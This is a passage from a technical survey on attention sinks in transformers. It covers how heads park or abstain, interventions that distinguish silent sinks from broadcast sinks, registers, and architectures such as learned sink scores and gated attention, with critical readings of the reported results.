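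The broad definition of a sink includes BOS, the first 64 positions of the passage, every newline, and any key that takes more than 5% of the attention in the passage. Some of these tokens are probably content. For example, a character's name in the opening lines would count as a sink even if a head read it usefully. Newlines also vary. At layer 2, the residual stream at the first newline was 712 times as long as at the median token, which is a typical sign of a sink, but at most newlines its length was ordinary. A narrower definition could only lower the abstention rates. Longer passages could also change them, and Oskin notes that the sinks' share depends on passage length.

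Just over half of the attention that did not go to sinks fell on the current token and the 64 before it, and 18.4% fell on content words further back. Another 17.3% went to distant function tokens such as commas and articles. Oskin regards this last share as parked too, because copying what these heads attend to barely helped to predict the model's next token. This evidence is indirect, because a head can use a comma for something other than copying. Measuring the lengths of the value vectors at those tokens, or of the heads' outputs, would test this more directly.

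The census also shows that a single label describes little of what a typical head does. Oskin divided the attention outside sinks among twelve operations, such as attending to the preceding token or to an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the median head, the largest operation accounted for only 23% of that attention.

### An idle output and a dispensable parking place

Oskin also compared two interventions on heads in layers 0 and 8. The first set the head's output to zero. The second took the weight the head had placed on sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 keys. Spreading the weight harmed the model more than zeroing the output. Oskin gives no effect size and tested no other layers, but the output formula predicts this direction for a head with a short sink value.

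For example, zeroing head A removes a vector of length 0.057. Suppose its weight of 0.97 were instead spread evenly over 64 unit-length values with half their length along a shared direction, as in the earlier model of values. The average of those values has length about 0.51, so the head would write a vector of length 0.5, nearly nine times as long as the one that zeroing removed. Later layers would receive a strong signal unrelated to what the head normally does.

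A head's output is idle if the model works as well without it. This does not make its parking place dispensable, which would require the model to work as well when the head has to put its attention somewhere else. A head with a worthless output can still depend completely on the sink, because the sink's key keeps attention away from the other values. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction, suggesting that BOS may matter to the whole model even if many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

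In another of Oskin's experiments, both the model's loss and its attention to the sink depended heavily on which parts of the keys were kept. Mistral-7B encodes position by rotating 64 pairs of coordinates in each key at different speeds. On documents of 8,000 tokens, Oskin kept only the 15 slowest pairs in every key more than 1,024 tokens old, and the loss rose by only 0.03 nats. When Oskin kept the 15 fastest pairs instead, the sink's share of attention fell from 0.459 to 0.0005 and the loss rose by 6.85 nats.

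That cut also destroys matches with distant content, so it does not isolate the sink. But losing the sink alone can do damage on this scale. The jump in perplexity that Xiao and colleagues measured when they dropped the first four tokens corresponds to 6.86 nats, although nearly all the distant text was missing both before and after. (The near-identical figures are a coincidence, since the models and texts differ.)

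The position assigned to the sink's key also matters. Oskin ran Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with a sliding window that always kept the sink. With the sink at its true distance, the loss rose by 0.58 nats in Mistral and 1.15 in Llama by one million tokens. When Oskin rotated the key as if the sink were within the range of distances seen in training, the loss stayed flat. The sink was available in both conditions, but queries could match its key reliably only in the second.

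### A procedure for measuring parking

The following steps combine these measures in an order that avoids most of the errors above.

1. Give the model the input format it had in training. If it uses BOS, check that the software actually adds it, because the sink in some models depends on it. If it does not use BOS, vary the first token. The MMLU prompts in the 12-score study all began with the same words, so even in a Qwen model a head like C would have looked like B. Include several kinds of text as well, since a head such as the one described in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reads only on some.

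2. Leave out the first few queries. The first token has to give itself a weight of one, and the next few have little choice. On a nine-token prompt, a head that spreads its attention perfectly evenly has an average first-token weight of 0.31, enough to pass the usual sink threshold of 0.3. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variation in attention absolute position explains beyond the distance between tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share was 0.30 for queries at the first five positions and 0.03 at positions 12 to 24. Dropping about 25 queries removes most of this effect.

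3. Find all the sinks before measuring the weight on them. Look for keys at any position that receive high weight from many queries, and check whether each key stays the same across texts. Fu and colleagues suggest combining high weight with a short value, which works for sinks like A's but would exclude B's. It is better to record the value's length without filtering by it. Then add up the weights on all the sinks. (In gpt-oss, the recorded weights on tokens need not sum to one, because the model discards the share that goes to a learned sink term without rescaling the rest, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains.)

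4. Look at individual tokens before taking any average. A head that writes a vector of length 1 at one token in 200 and of length 0.01 everywhere else has an average output length of 0.015. It would pass for silent, and even the 99th percentile would miss the reading. Plot the whole distribution, inspect the tokens with the longest outputs, and repeat the count with several thresholds, such as 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, since no principle favours one of them.

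5. Compare the output's length at parked tokens with the same head's output at the tokens where it writes most. This avoids the problem of layers in which nearly every head is idle. If the head never writes much, compare it with heads in other layers, and measure all of them after $W_O$. Many studies measure before $W_O$, including *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026). For counting idle heads the choice seems to matter little: in three models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 8.6% of heads on average with the one version and 8.3% with the other.

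6. If a head parks but its output is not short, compare the output's direction across prompts, at the same position and with different first tokens where the model allows it. A high cosine indicates a constant vector, and a low one indicates that something about the prompt gets through. The stable rank of the outputs, which measures how many directions they vary in, and swaps of sink values between prompts can test this further.

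7. Intervene, because a short vector can still matter and a long one may not. Zeroing the output at parked tokens tests whether the model needs anything the head writes there. Replacing it with its average over other texts tests whether the model needs the part that varies. Moving the weight off the sink tests whether the model needs the parking place. Run these tests on many heads at once as well as singly, and record both loss and task accuracy.

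## Heads that look parked but pass on information

A head can direct nearly all its attention to one token and still write a vector that later layers depend on. In an attention map with queries as rows and keys as columns, such a head produces the same bright vertical stripe as a parked one. Su and colleagues list the short value vectors at sinks as key evidence that heads use sinks to do nothing, but this evidence applies only to sinks whose value vectors are short.

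Fesser and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms behind the stripe. In adaptive NOP (named after the processor instruction that does nothing), certain tokens attend to a sink whose value vector is near zero. In broadcast, the sink's value vector has an ordinary length, so the head adds the same vector to many tokens. They trained small models on one task for each mechanism, then looked for the same signs in large vision transformers.

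### Two toy tasks

In the conditional-damping task from the opening section, a single head has to output zero for some random vectors and reproduce the others. Fesser and colleagues varied the share of vectors that required a zero, from 10% to 90%. A sink formed at every setting, and formed fastest when the share was about half. A weaker sink also formed when the target was a shrunken copy of the input rather than zero.

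They then trained a variant with a dedicated token at position 0, which was the same in every sequence and did not count towards the error. The head gave this token 99.3% of its attention where it had to add nothing, and 1.2%, less than an even share, where it had to write something. After $W_O$, the dedicated token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary values.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer transformer receives 32 random vectors. A fixed direction $u$ determines which of them is the source, and every position must output its own vector plus a rotated copy of the source:

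$$j^* = \arg\max_j\, (x_j \cdot u), \qquad y_i = x_i + R\,x_{j^*},$$

where $R$ is a fixed rotation. Both the position of the source and its content change from one sequence to the next, so the head cannot solve the task with a constant key or a constant value. In the trained model, the source received 93% of attention in layer 1 and 97% in layer 2.

The source's value delivers the copy in layer 2 but not in layer 1, although the task needs the value in both layers. Zeroing it doesn't reveal this difference, because the error rose in both cases, from 0.048 to 4.37 in layer 1 and to 3.07 in layer 2. Fesser and colleagues therefore replaced the value with the source's value from another sequence. If the value carries the message, every output should shift by the difference between the two rotated source vectors, which one can calculate in advance. The average shift had a cosine similarity of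 0.94 with the calculated one in layer 2, but only 0.16 in layer 1. Inserting an ordinary token's value in layer 2 changed the outputs by almost as much as the swap, but didn't move them towards the calculated result.

### Value length and stable rank

Fesser and colleagues use two measurements to tell the mechanisms apart. One is the length of the sink value divided by the typical length of the other values in the same head. The other is the stable rank of the head's output. Write the head's outputs for one input as the rows of a matrix $U$, with one row per token. If $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of $U$, which measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, the stable rank is

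$$\operatorname{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank of a head's output matrix equals one when all rows are multiples of a single vector, and $m$ when they extend equally far in $m$ directions. If every token gives the sink a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, each row is a multiple of $v_s$ plus a remainder no longer than $\epsilon V_{\max}$. A long $v_s$ dominates the remainder, so the rows are nearly parallel and the stable rank is close to one. If $v_s$ is close to zero, only the remainder is left and the stable rank can take almost any value.

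A stable rank near one is not enough to identify a broadcast sink. A vision head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has no sink, but its stable rank is also near one because it writes the same vector to every token. More importantly, the stable rank describes a single input, so it can't show whether the vector depends on the input. In the previous section's example, head B added the same vector on both prompts and head C added a different one on each, but both would have a stable rank near one within each prompt.

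### Two groups of sinks in a vision model

A vision transformer usually has an extra token, [CLS], that collects a summary of the image patches. The model has no causal mask, so the first position isn't isolated from later ones. Fesser and colleagues found that in three large models, [CLS] was the main sink in early layers and patches were the main sinks in later ones. Few heads formed these sinks. In DINOv2-L, a model trained on unlabelled images, some heads formed a sink on nearly 80% of inputs, while neighbouring heads never did.

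The larger DINOv2-G is the model with the two groups of sinks mentioned earlier. Sinks with short values occur mainly in early and middle layers. Sinks with values of ordinary length occur mainly in deeper layers, and their heads' outputs have a stable rank near one. (The text attributes the plot of these groups to the plain model, while its caption names a version with added register tokens. Fesser and colleagues report both groups in both versions.)

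These labels are only a rough first classification. In other vision models, Fesser and colleagues count a token as a sink if at least 90% of queries give it at least half their attention. They class the sink as NOP-like if the length ratio is at most 0.2 and as broadcast-like if it is at least 0.5. But a head that gives half its attention to a sink with a ratio of 0.2 could still write a vector 0.6 times as long as an ordinary value, because the other half goes to ordinary tokens. The counts also depend on how many queries must meet the attention threshold. In one model, the average number of NOP-like sinks per image fell from 0.25 to 0.02 when every query had to meet it.

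### Five interventions on a sink

Interventions can test what the two measurements leave open. Let $a$ be the weight on the sink. Replacing the sink value $v_s$ with another vector $v'$, while keeping all attention weights, changes the head's output by $a(v' - v_s)$. Blocking attention to the sink and rescaling the other weights changes it by $a(r - v_s)$, where $r$ is again the weighted average of the other values. The expected effects follow from these two expressions:

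| Intervention | Value near zero | Long value, same for every input | Long value that depends on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the sink value to zero | small | large | large |
| Insert the head's mean sink value | small | small | large |
| Insert another input's sink value | small | small | large |
| Insert an ordinary token's value | large | large | large |
| Block attention to the sink | large | large | large |

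The last two interventions, inserting an ordinary value and blocking, should disrupt all three kinds of sink, so they serve as controls. Inserting an ordinary value shows that the attention weights are strong enough to pass something on, and blocking shows whether the model depends on the sink. Zeroing then distinguishes a silent sink from the other two kinds, and the swap and mean interventions distinguish a sink that adds a constant from one that passes on information.

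In the conditional-damping model, zeroing the sink value left the error at 0.019, while replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error to 0.500 and blocking the sink raised it to 0.144. Swapping the sink value between sequences had no effect, and could not have had one, because the dedicated token was identical in every sequence.

The results in pretrained vision transformers are more informative because nothing determined them in advance. Fesser and colleagues measured how much each intervention changed the patch representations in the final layer. At sinks with short values, the zeroing and swapping results described earlier fit the table's predictions for a value near zero, and at sinks with long values they fit its predictions for a constant. Substituting the head's mean sink value had effects similar to swapping, and blocking attention to either kind of sink was disruptive. The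 toy task, which requires a message, therefore gives a misleading picture of the sinks with long values.

### Whether a constant broadcast is abstention

A head that adds only a fixed vector counts as abstaining. The heads behind many of Fesser and colleagues' broadcast-like sinks may therefore count as abstaining, even though the model relies on the vector they add.

Replacing the sink's value with one from another image cannot fully rule out that a head passes on information, because the swap leaves the attention weights unchanged. Even if the sink's value is constant, its contribution to the head's output varies with the weight on it. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.9 at patches showing sky and 0.3 at patches showing a bird. The sink then contributes three times as much to the residual stream at the sky patches, and a later layer could use this difference, which the swap would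 preserve.

The values may also contain some image-specific content, since the swap still had some effect. The test measured patch representations, so it could have missed content that only the [CLS] summary uses.

### A first token that shows through

The sink value in Qwen-2.5-3B varies with the first token. Ruscio and colleagues examined the twenty heads with the highest weight on position 0, using the 300 prompts described earlier, which differed only in their first token. For each head, they found the direction in which the output at position 64 varied most and tested how well the first token's identity predicted the output along that direction. They kept three heads, all in layer 5.

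| Head in layer 5 | Weight on position 0 | Share of all variation along the main direction | Share of that explained by the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| H10 | 1.000 | 60% | 91% |
| H11 | 0.997 | 34% | 86% |
| H15 | 0.979 | 35% | 17% |

The well-known figures of 91% and 86% therefore apply to only part of each output, about 55% and 29% of its total variation. Only the first token changed, so it must have caused the rest of the variation too. This means H15's low score reflects the limits of the regression rather than another source of information.

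The regression also has a more basic problem, which is that it predicts from token identity, so in cross-validation it can only predict for tokens that also occur in its training data. Ruscio and colleagues drew the first tokens from a vocabulary range of 1,000 to 20,000. If these numbers are frequency ranks, 300 draws would contain only two or three repeated pairs and the regression could hardly have worked, so the actual pool was presumably smaller. The result shows that the first token's identity reaches the output of these heads, but the percentages are a poor measure of how much of that information reaches it.

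Within a single text, such a head writes nearly the same vector at every token where it parks. Ruscio and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations at Qwen's strongest sinks to identify which of four topics a Wikipedia passage was about. It was right 22% of the time, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The first token sets the bias that the sink supplies for the whole text.

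This counts as abstention if we compare tokens within a text, but not if we compare texts with different first tokens. Fu and colleagues' experiment on the related Qwen3 models suggests that later layers hardly use the difference between such texts, since zeroing the first token's value in strongly parked heads left benchmark scores unchanged. We could test this directly in these layer 5 heads by swapping the value between texts with different first tokens and measuring the loss.

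### A global signal in omni-modal models

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, argue that sink values act as a global signal in models that process video, audio and text together. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sink values are short, but their coordinates are not uniformly small. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.755 improved the result on a test of audio-visual hallucination by 1.36 points, while removing one with a score of 0.776 lowered it by 3.91. (These totals appear to add the changes on the test's two parts, so the average change would be about half as large.)

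Yoo and colleagues conclude from such cases that sink values do more than absorb attention. But removing a head also removes the information it takes from other tokens. If the sink gets about three quarters of the attention, the remaining quarter goes to other tokens, and differences in what the heads take from those tokens could explain why only one of the heads matters.

Zeroing the largest coordinate of the sink's key nearly eliminated attention to sinks and lowered accuracy on DailyOmni, a question-answering benchmark, from 54.1% to 48.6%. The drop shows that the model needs somewhere to park attention, but it does not isolate the effect of the sink's value, because the intervention also sends attention to other tokens.

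A third experiment tests the claim more directly. Yoo and colleagues rotated the outputs of heads at ordinary tokens towards the direction of the sink's value vector, without changing their length. Scores on three parts of the hallucination test rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and attention to the sinks decreased. This would be expected if the model attends to sinks partly to obtain this vector. The gains are small, though, and rotating the outputs towards an unrelated fixed direction would show whether this particular direction matters.

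"Global" here can only mean that many tokens receive the same vector. The sink is typically the first token, and if that token is a fixed part of the prompt format, the causal mask prevents its value from depending on the video. When Yoo and colleagues lifted the mask so that sink positions could attend to the whole input, head outputs there stayed nearly identical and accuracy rose by 0.09 to 0.25 points. A bias explains these observations well enough, and there is little sign that the sink normally summarises the input.

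### A robot policy with two kinds of stripe

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, examined π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model generates 50 action tokens together, and each attends to all the others and to a prefix of BOS, image and language tokens. Earlier work called the first and last action tokens "radial action sinks" because they receive a lot of attention.

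The stripe is faint when averaged over layers. The two endpoints get 5.4% of the attention among action tokens, compared with an even share of 4.0%. The excess depends on position. In layer 0, it disappeared when Zheng and colleagues removed the rotation of queries and keys, and it moved to two middle tokens when they gave those tokens the extreme positions. Although attention that goes to a fixed place regardless of content looks like parking, the endpoints' value vectors had ordinary lengths (1.03 and 1.02 times the average), and each endpoint contributed about one and a half times as much to the attention output as the average action token.

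The policy nevertheless performed about as well without the endpoint values. It completed 113 of 250 simulated episodes before any intervention. Zeroing the endpoint values changed the success rate by +2.8 percentage points and blocking attention to them changed it by +3.2, and neither change is clearly different from zero. Replacing the direction of the endpoint values with the direction from another observation lowered the success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 points, depending on the observation. The same replacement at two early action tokens lowered it by 25 to 28 points. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is flawed, because the robot carries out only the first five actions before planning again, so it executes both of the early tokens but never the last one. Still, a value can clearly have ordinary length without success depending on it.

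The BOS token looks more like a sink. In layer 1 it received 78% of the attention, and its value had a length of 0.73, against medians of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for language tokens. A cut-off of 0.2 would class it as silent. But zeroing that value changed the generated actions by a median of 0.238 in normalised units, while replacing it with the BOS value from another observation changed them by only 0.003. This pattern matches the table of interventions' entry for a constant that the model responds to. Short values can therefore have visible effects when many queries receive them in many layers.

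The model responded to the constant but did not benefit from it. Zeroing the BOS value raised the number of successful episodes from 107 to 140 of 250, and by 6.0 points in a second run. Zheng and colleagues tested one checkpoint on five tasks and leave the cause open. The bias account also does not explain why blocking attention to BOS changed the actions less than zeroing its value did, by a median of 0.036. Blocking changes a head's output by the length of $a(r - v_s)$, and zeroing changes it by the length of $a v_s$, so blocking should have the larger effect when $v_s$ is this short.

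### Registers

Registers are extra tokens added to a vision transformer. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes them as placeholders that let the model compute internally without altering the image tokens. Darcet and colleagues introduced them in response to a finding, summarised in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025), that very large DINOv2 models store information about the whole image in patches that otherwise contain redundant information.

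A stripe over a register doesn't necessarily indicate communication, because heads also park on registers. In the version of DINOv2-G with four registers, the registers captured nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks among the patches and [CLS]. Fesser and colleagues found that most register sinks had short value vectors, and that only a smaller group had values of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank near one. Registers in this model therefore serve mainly as parking places, although they were designed as working space.

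Other models use registers more for content. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds them to each image in a sequence, uses them to exchange information between the images, and keeps them for later tasks. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds both uses together in image generators. Linear classifiers trained on register activations from the fifth of twelve blocks performed worst on the registers with the largest activations. Registers with moderate activations held varied information about the image, and some attended to particular regions, such as the background or a bird's beak.

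Such classifiers show what information a register contains, but a head may not pass that information on. Other tokens receive the register's value, and $W_V$ can discard most of the register's content when computing it. An information-rich register can therefore contribute little or no information through one head but a lot through another. We can only determine how much a given head passes on by intervening on the value in that head.

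### What to show before calling a head parked

A head counts as parked only if its attention is concentrated and the key it attends to is constant. The toy broadcast head isn't parked because its target depends on the content. The robot policy's endpoints receive far too little attention to qualify.

Whether the parked head also abstains depends on its output. The previous section's procedure tests this by replacing that output with its average over other inputs. This test is more complete than swapping sink values because it also removes any signal in the varying attention weights and any information from other tokens. The inputs must differ in everything that could have affected the sink, which in a vision transformer is the whole image. The test must also measure an outcome that would get worse if the removed information mattered.

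## Models with a built-in way to abstain

In an ordinary transformer, a head has to learn to use some token as a place to park its attention. Some recent models build such a place into the architecture, and others let the head scale down its output so that it doesn't need one. Su and colleagues sort these designs into modified softmax functions, learnable attention biases and gated attention. In any of them, a head can abstain without showing a sink in its attention map.

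### Extra terms in the softmax denominator

The smallest change is to add one to the denominator, as Evan Miller proposed in 2023. For a score $z_j$ on token $j$, the weight becomes

$$A_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{1 + \sum_l e^{z_l}} .$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to adding a key whose score is always 0 and whose value is the zero vector, because $e^0 = 1$. The weights on the real tokens then add up to $\sigma(L)$, where $L$ is the log-sum-exp of their scores, so their total can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Lowering every real token's score by the same amount shrinks the output, whereas it has no effect in ordinary softmax.

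The head still has to learn to use the built-in way to abstain. If 1,000 visible tokens all score 0, together they keep 0.999 of the attention. To bring their total down to 0.01, every score has to fall to about −11.5. If the keys share a component, a query can lower all the scores this far by pointing away from it.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models replace the 1 added to the softmax denominator with a learned term $e^{b}$, where each head has its own sink score $b$. Setting $b = 0$ gives the 1 again. The real tokens now share a total attention weight of $\sigma(L - b)$, which is the earlier gate expression for ordinary softmax with the sink's score replaced by the fixed number $b$. The query can therefore change only $L$, whereas in an ordinary head it also affects the sink's score.

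A learned key restores that dependence. The head gets an extra key $k_*$ and value $v_*$ as parameters. The extra key's score is $q_i \cdot k_* / \sqrt{d_h}$, and the output is

$$h_i = W_O\Big(A_{i*}\,v_* + \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j\Big).$$

No input can change $k_*$, so it is a strictly constant key. A parked head adds nothing if the designer fixes $v_*$ at zero, but it can add a fixed vector if $v_*$ is learned. Gu and colleagues trained small language models with both versions, and in both the sink moved from the first token to the learned key. When they added a learned value without a learned key, the sink stayed on the first token.

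### A gate on the head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, leave softmax alone and multiply its result by a gate:

$$g_i = \sigma(W_\theta x_i), \qquad h_i = W_O\Big(g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised residual stream at the current token, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The gate can be a vector, with one number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the head's output, or a single number for the whole head. A head can abstain by bringing its gate close to zero, wherever its attention goes, so it needs no constant key. Qiu and colleagues name *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko and colleagues, 2023) as the closest earlier work. That paper gated attention in BERT and vision transformers to remove extreme activations, which make a model's numbers hard to store at low precision.

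Both approaches have reached large models. Fu and colleagues list gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 as models with a learned sink score, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as gated models. Llama 3 and Qwen3 use ordinary softmax. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) adds Kimi K3 to the gated models. It has gates in the 24 of its 93 layers that attend to the whole text. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a state of fixed size and has no weights that must sum to one.

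### The same silence in four recordings

Suppose a head has little to contribute at some token and should write only 0.01 of its reading $r$, the average value of the ordinary tokens. Within that reading, one content word has a share of 0.6. The four designs can produce this output with very different recordings:

| Design | Weight on first token | Weight on content word | Sum over real tokens | Where the abstention shows |
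|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, silent sink | 0.99 | 0.006 | 1 | first column of the map |
| Added one or learned sink score | near 0 | 0.006 | 0.01 | weight missing from the map |
| Learned key with zero value | near 0 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.99 in an extra column |
| Sigmoid gate | near 0 | 0.6 | 1 | gate value of 0.01 |

An analyst who looks for weight on the first token will conclude that the head is parked in the first row and active in the other three, although it writes the same vector in all four. The gated head is the most misleading, because its attention map looks just like that of a head reading the content word.

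Software can make a head with a learned sink score look the same. If a plotting tool rescales each row to sum to one, the weight of 0.006 becomes 0.6. Fu and colleagues describe a fast implementation that computes ordinary softmax over the real tokens and multiplies the result by $\sigma(L - b)$. Weights recorded before that multiplication sum to one and show no sign of the sink. A tool that keeps only the columns for tokens also drops the extra column of a learned key.

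Entropy can mislead in the opposite direction, making diffuse attention look sharply focused. If a head spreads a total weight of 0.01 evenly over 1,000 tokens, its attention to them is as diffuse as possible, but the usual formula gives only 0.115 nats. That is slightly less than the 0.13 nats for a head with 0.97 of its attention on one key.

Measuring the length of the attention output after the gate avoids these errors. In Qiu and colleagues' gated model, the average magnitude of the attention output was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. Their model without gates had an average close to 0.05, so the gated heads wrote about as little as ordinary heads do with a sink.

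A model can also use several routes at once. Fu and colleagues report that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still attract substantial attention despite the learned sink score, and they expect that hidden sinks can form in gated models too. If the sinks are silent, the share of the reading that gets through is

$$g_i\Big(1 - A_{i*} - \sum_{s \in S} A_{is}\Big),$$

where $A_{i*}$ is the weight on the learned key or sink term, $S$ is the set of real tokens that act as sinks, and any part a model lacks drops out ($g_i = 1$ without a gate, $A_{i*} = 0$ without a virtual key). A head can be nearly silent when none of the three parts looks extreme by itself. A gate of 0.2, a virtual weight of 0.5 and a first-token weight of 0.4 let through only 0.02.

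### Which gates remove the sink

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants in dense models with 1.7 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion. In the mixture-of-experts models, each token uses only a few of many parallel MLPs, so only 2.54 billion parameters are active at a time. They trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The table gives results for mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column is the largest value in the residual stream, averaged over layers.

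| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head and coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Applied to each value before averaging | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
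| Separate, but never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The gates that nearly remove the sink control whether a head writes, separately for each head and each token. A gate shared across heads cannot silence one head while another reads. A gate on the values depends on the token a head reads from, so it cannot silence the head at one query and leave it active at the next. Wang's small models with a learned factor on each value showed the same limitation.

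The gate in the last row is the most informative control. It has the same form as the one in the second row, but its values range from 0.5 to 1, so it can at most halve the output. With this gate, the sink stayed almost as strong as without one.

By the paper's own numbers, a shared gate and a gate on the values each reduce attention to the first token by more than a third, from 46.7% to about 30%, although its text says they do not reduce it. Both still leave a substantial sink, even though the gate on the values shrinks the largest activation to 125.

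The improvement in perplexity is a poor measure of how much models gain from being able to abstain. The gate that never falls below 0.5 still achieved nearly half of the full improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to non-linearity. Without a gate, $W_V$ and $W_O$ act as a single linear map of limited rank, and any non-linear step between them makes the head more expressive. When they normalised each head's output without using a gate, perplexity fell to 5.847, about two thirds of the full improvement. Normalisation brings every output to a standard length before a learned rescaling, which should make it harder for a head to have near-zero output at some tokens and substantial output at others.

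Extra parameters explain little of the gain. The full gate adds 201 million parameters, but adding 400 million as extra experts only lowered perplexity to 5.964. A gate with one number per head adds 1.6 million and lowers perplexity much more than the extra experts did. In the dense models, Qiu and colleagues narrowed the MLPs to keep the total size equal, and the gate still helped, though by less. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with the gate and 6.180 without it.

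Gated models also scored better on longer texts. Qiu and colleagues first trained both dense models to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, their scores on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, were almost equal, at 79.77 with the gate and 79.50 without. They then extended the limit to 128,000 tokens using YaRN, a method that changes how queries and keys rotate with position. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ordinary one 31.65. The extension also lowered the ordinary model's score at 32,000 tokens from 79.50 to 37.94.

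Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary heads use the sink to regulate their attention and that the changed rotation disturbs the sink, whereas a gate does not depend on rotation. This fits Oskin's finding that queries match the sink's key reliably only at distances seen in training.

### A small comparison in which the gate stayed open

Rizwan and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect on the sink in much smaller models. They trained four architectures of about one million parameters on an artificial retrieval task, with three random seeds each. The sequences contained 96 tokens of partly random filler, with several key–value pairs hidden among them and a question about one of the keys at the end. The longest texts in these experiments had 768 tokens, although the paper's title refers to a million.

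The plain softmax model gave the first token 31.6% of its attention on average, and the gated model gave it 26.1%. This 5.5-point difference could easily be chance, because the three plain runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. They also tested two models that combine linear and gated layers, which averaged 18.3% and 20.2%, but neither learned the retrieval task, so those figures are hard to interpret.

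The effect may have been small because the gates stayed mostly open. Their values averaged 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' best model, so the heads seldom used them to abstain. Qiu and colleagues' control with a minimum gate value of 0.5 had a similar average, 0.653, and kept its sink. The gates may have stayed open because training was short, at 1,500 steps of 16 sequences, or about 2.3 million tokens, compared with 400 billion for Qiu and colleagues. This wasn't tested with a longer run, and the task and model size also differ. The result does show that a gate in the architecture is weak evidence that heads abstain through it.

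The training objective made a much larger difference. The models normally had to predict the next token at every position as well as answer the question. When Rizwan and colleagues scored the plain model only on its answer, attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9% (4.6% to 5.1% across three seeds). Accuracy hardly changed, at 33.3% against 32.0%, though both figures are only modestly above the 25% a model would get by naming any value in the text.

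Rizwan and colleagues compare these shares with an even split over 96 tokens, about 1% each. That baseline is too low for a causal model, because early queries can attend to only a few tokens. A head that attended evenly to every visible token would give the first token 4.4% of its attention on average. The normal objective therefore produced a sink with about seven times that share, while the model trained only on its answer had practically no sink.

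### Head collapse

Fu and colleagues interpret sinks as gates, which lets them compare heads across architectures. They define a head's importance as its average gate value over all tokens. The gate value is $1 - a$ for a head with weight $a$ on a silent sink or learned sink term, and the sigmoid value for a gated head. In Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, a few heads had high averages and many had very low ones. They call this head collapse, after the way mixture-of-experts models tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Many heads therefore remain mostly silent even in models whose attention maps no longer show it.

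To study how this imbalance develops, Fu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with ordinary softmax, a learned sink score or a gate. They measured imbalance by the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of importance within a layer divided by its mean. The CV rose early and sharply in gated models and more gradually in the others. The researchers attribute this difference to gated heads being able to close from the start, while ordinary heads must first develop a sink with a small value. The timing fits this explanation, but no experiment blocked one step to test whether the next still occurred.

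They then added a term to the training loss that penalises imbalance,

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} N_h \,\mathrm{CV}_\ell^{\,2},$$

where $N_h$ is the number of heads per layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The average score over ten benchmarks rose in all nine combinations of size and design, by 0.15 to 1.40 points, and held-out loss fell in all nine. So some of the idle capacity was probably useful. The published averages have no spread over seeds, but nine improvements out of nine are unlikely to be chance.

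The term "collapse" may still exaggerate the problem, because a head that seldom reads has a low average gate value even if it does exactly what is needed. The average also ignores the length of the vector the head writes when its gate is open. In the 2B models without the penalty, the same heads dominated on every dataset tested, which makes it less likely that the others were specialised for one kind of text, though they could still respond to rare tokens that occur in every dataset.

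The differences between the designs were smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Fu and colleagues write that gated attention performed best at every size, which is true of the models trained with the penalty. Without it, average scores were:

| Model size | Ordinary softmax | Learned sink score | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 39.54 | 40.31 | 40.43 |
| 1B | 42.59 | 43.27 | 42.69 |
| 2B | 45.46 | 46.35 | 46.30 |

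Both built-in designs beat ordinary softmax at all three model sizes, and the learned sink score did slightly better than the gate at 1B and 2B.

### Gating and the two kinds of sink

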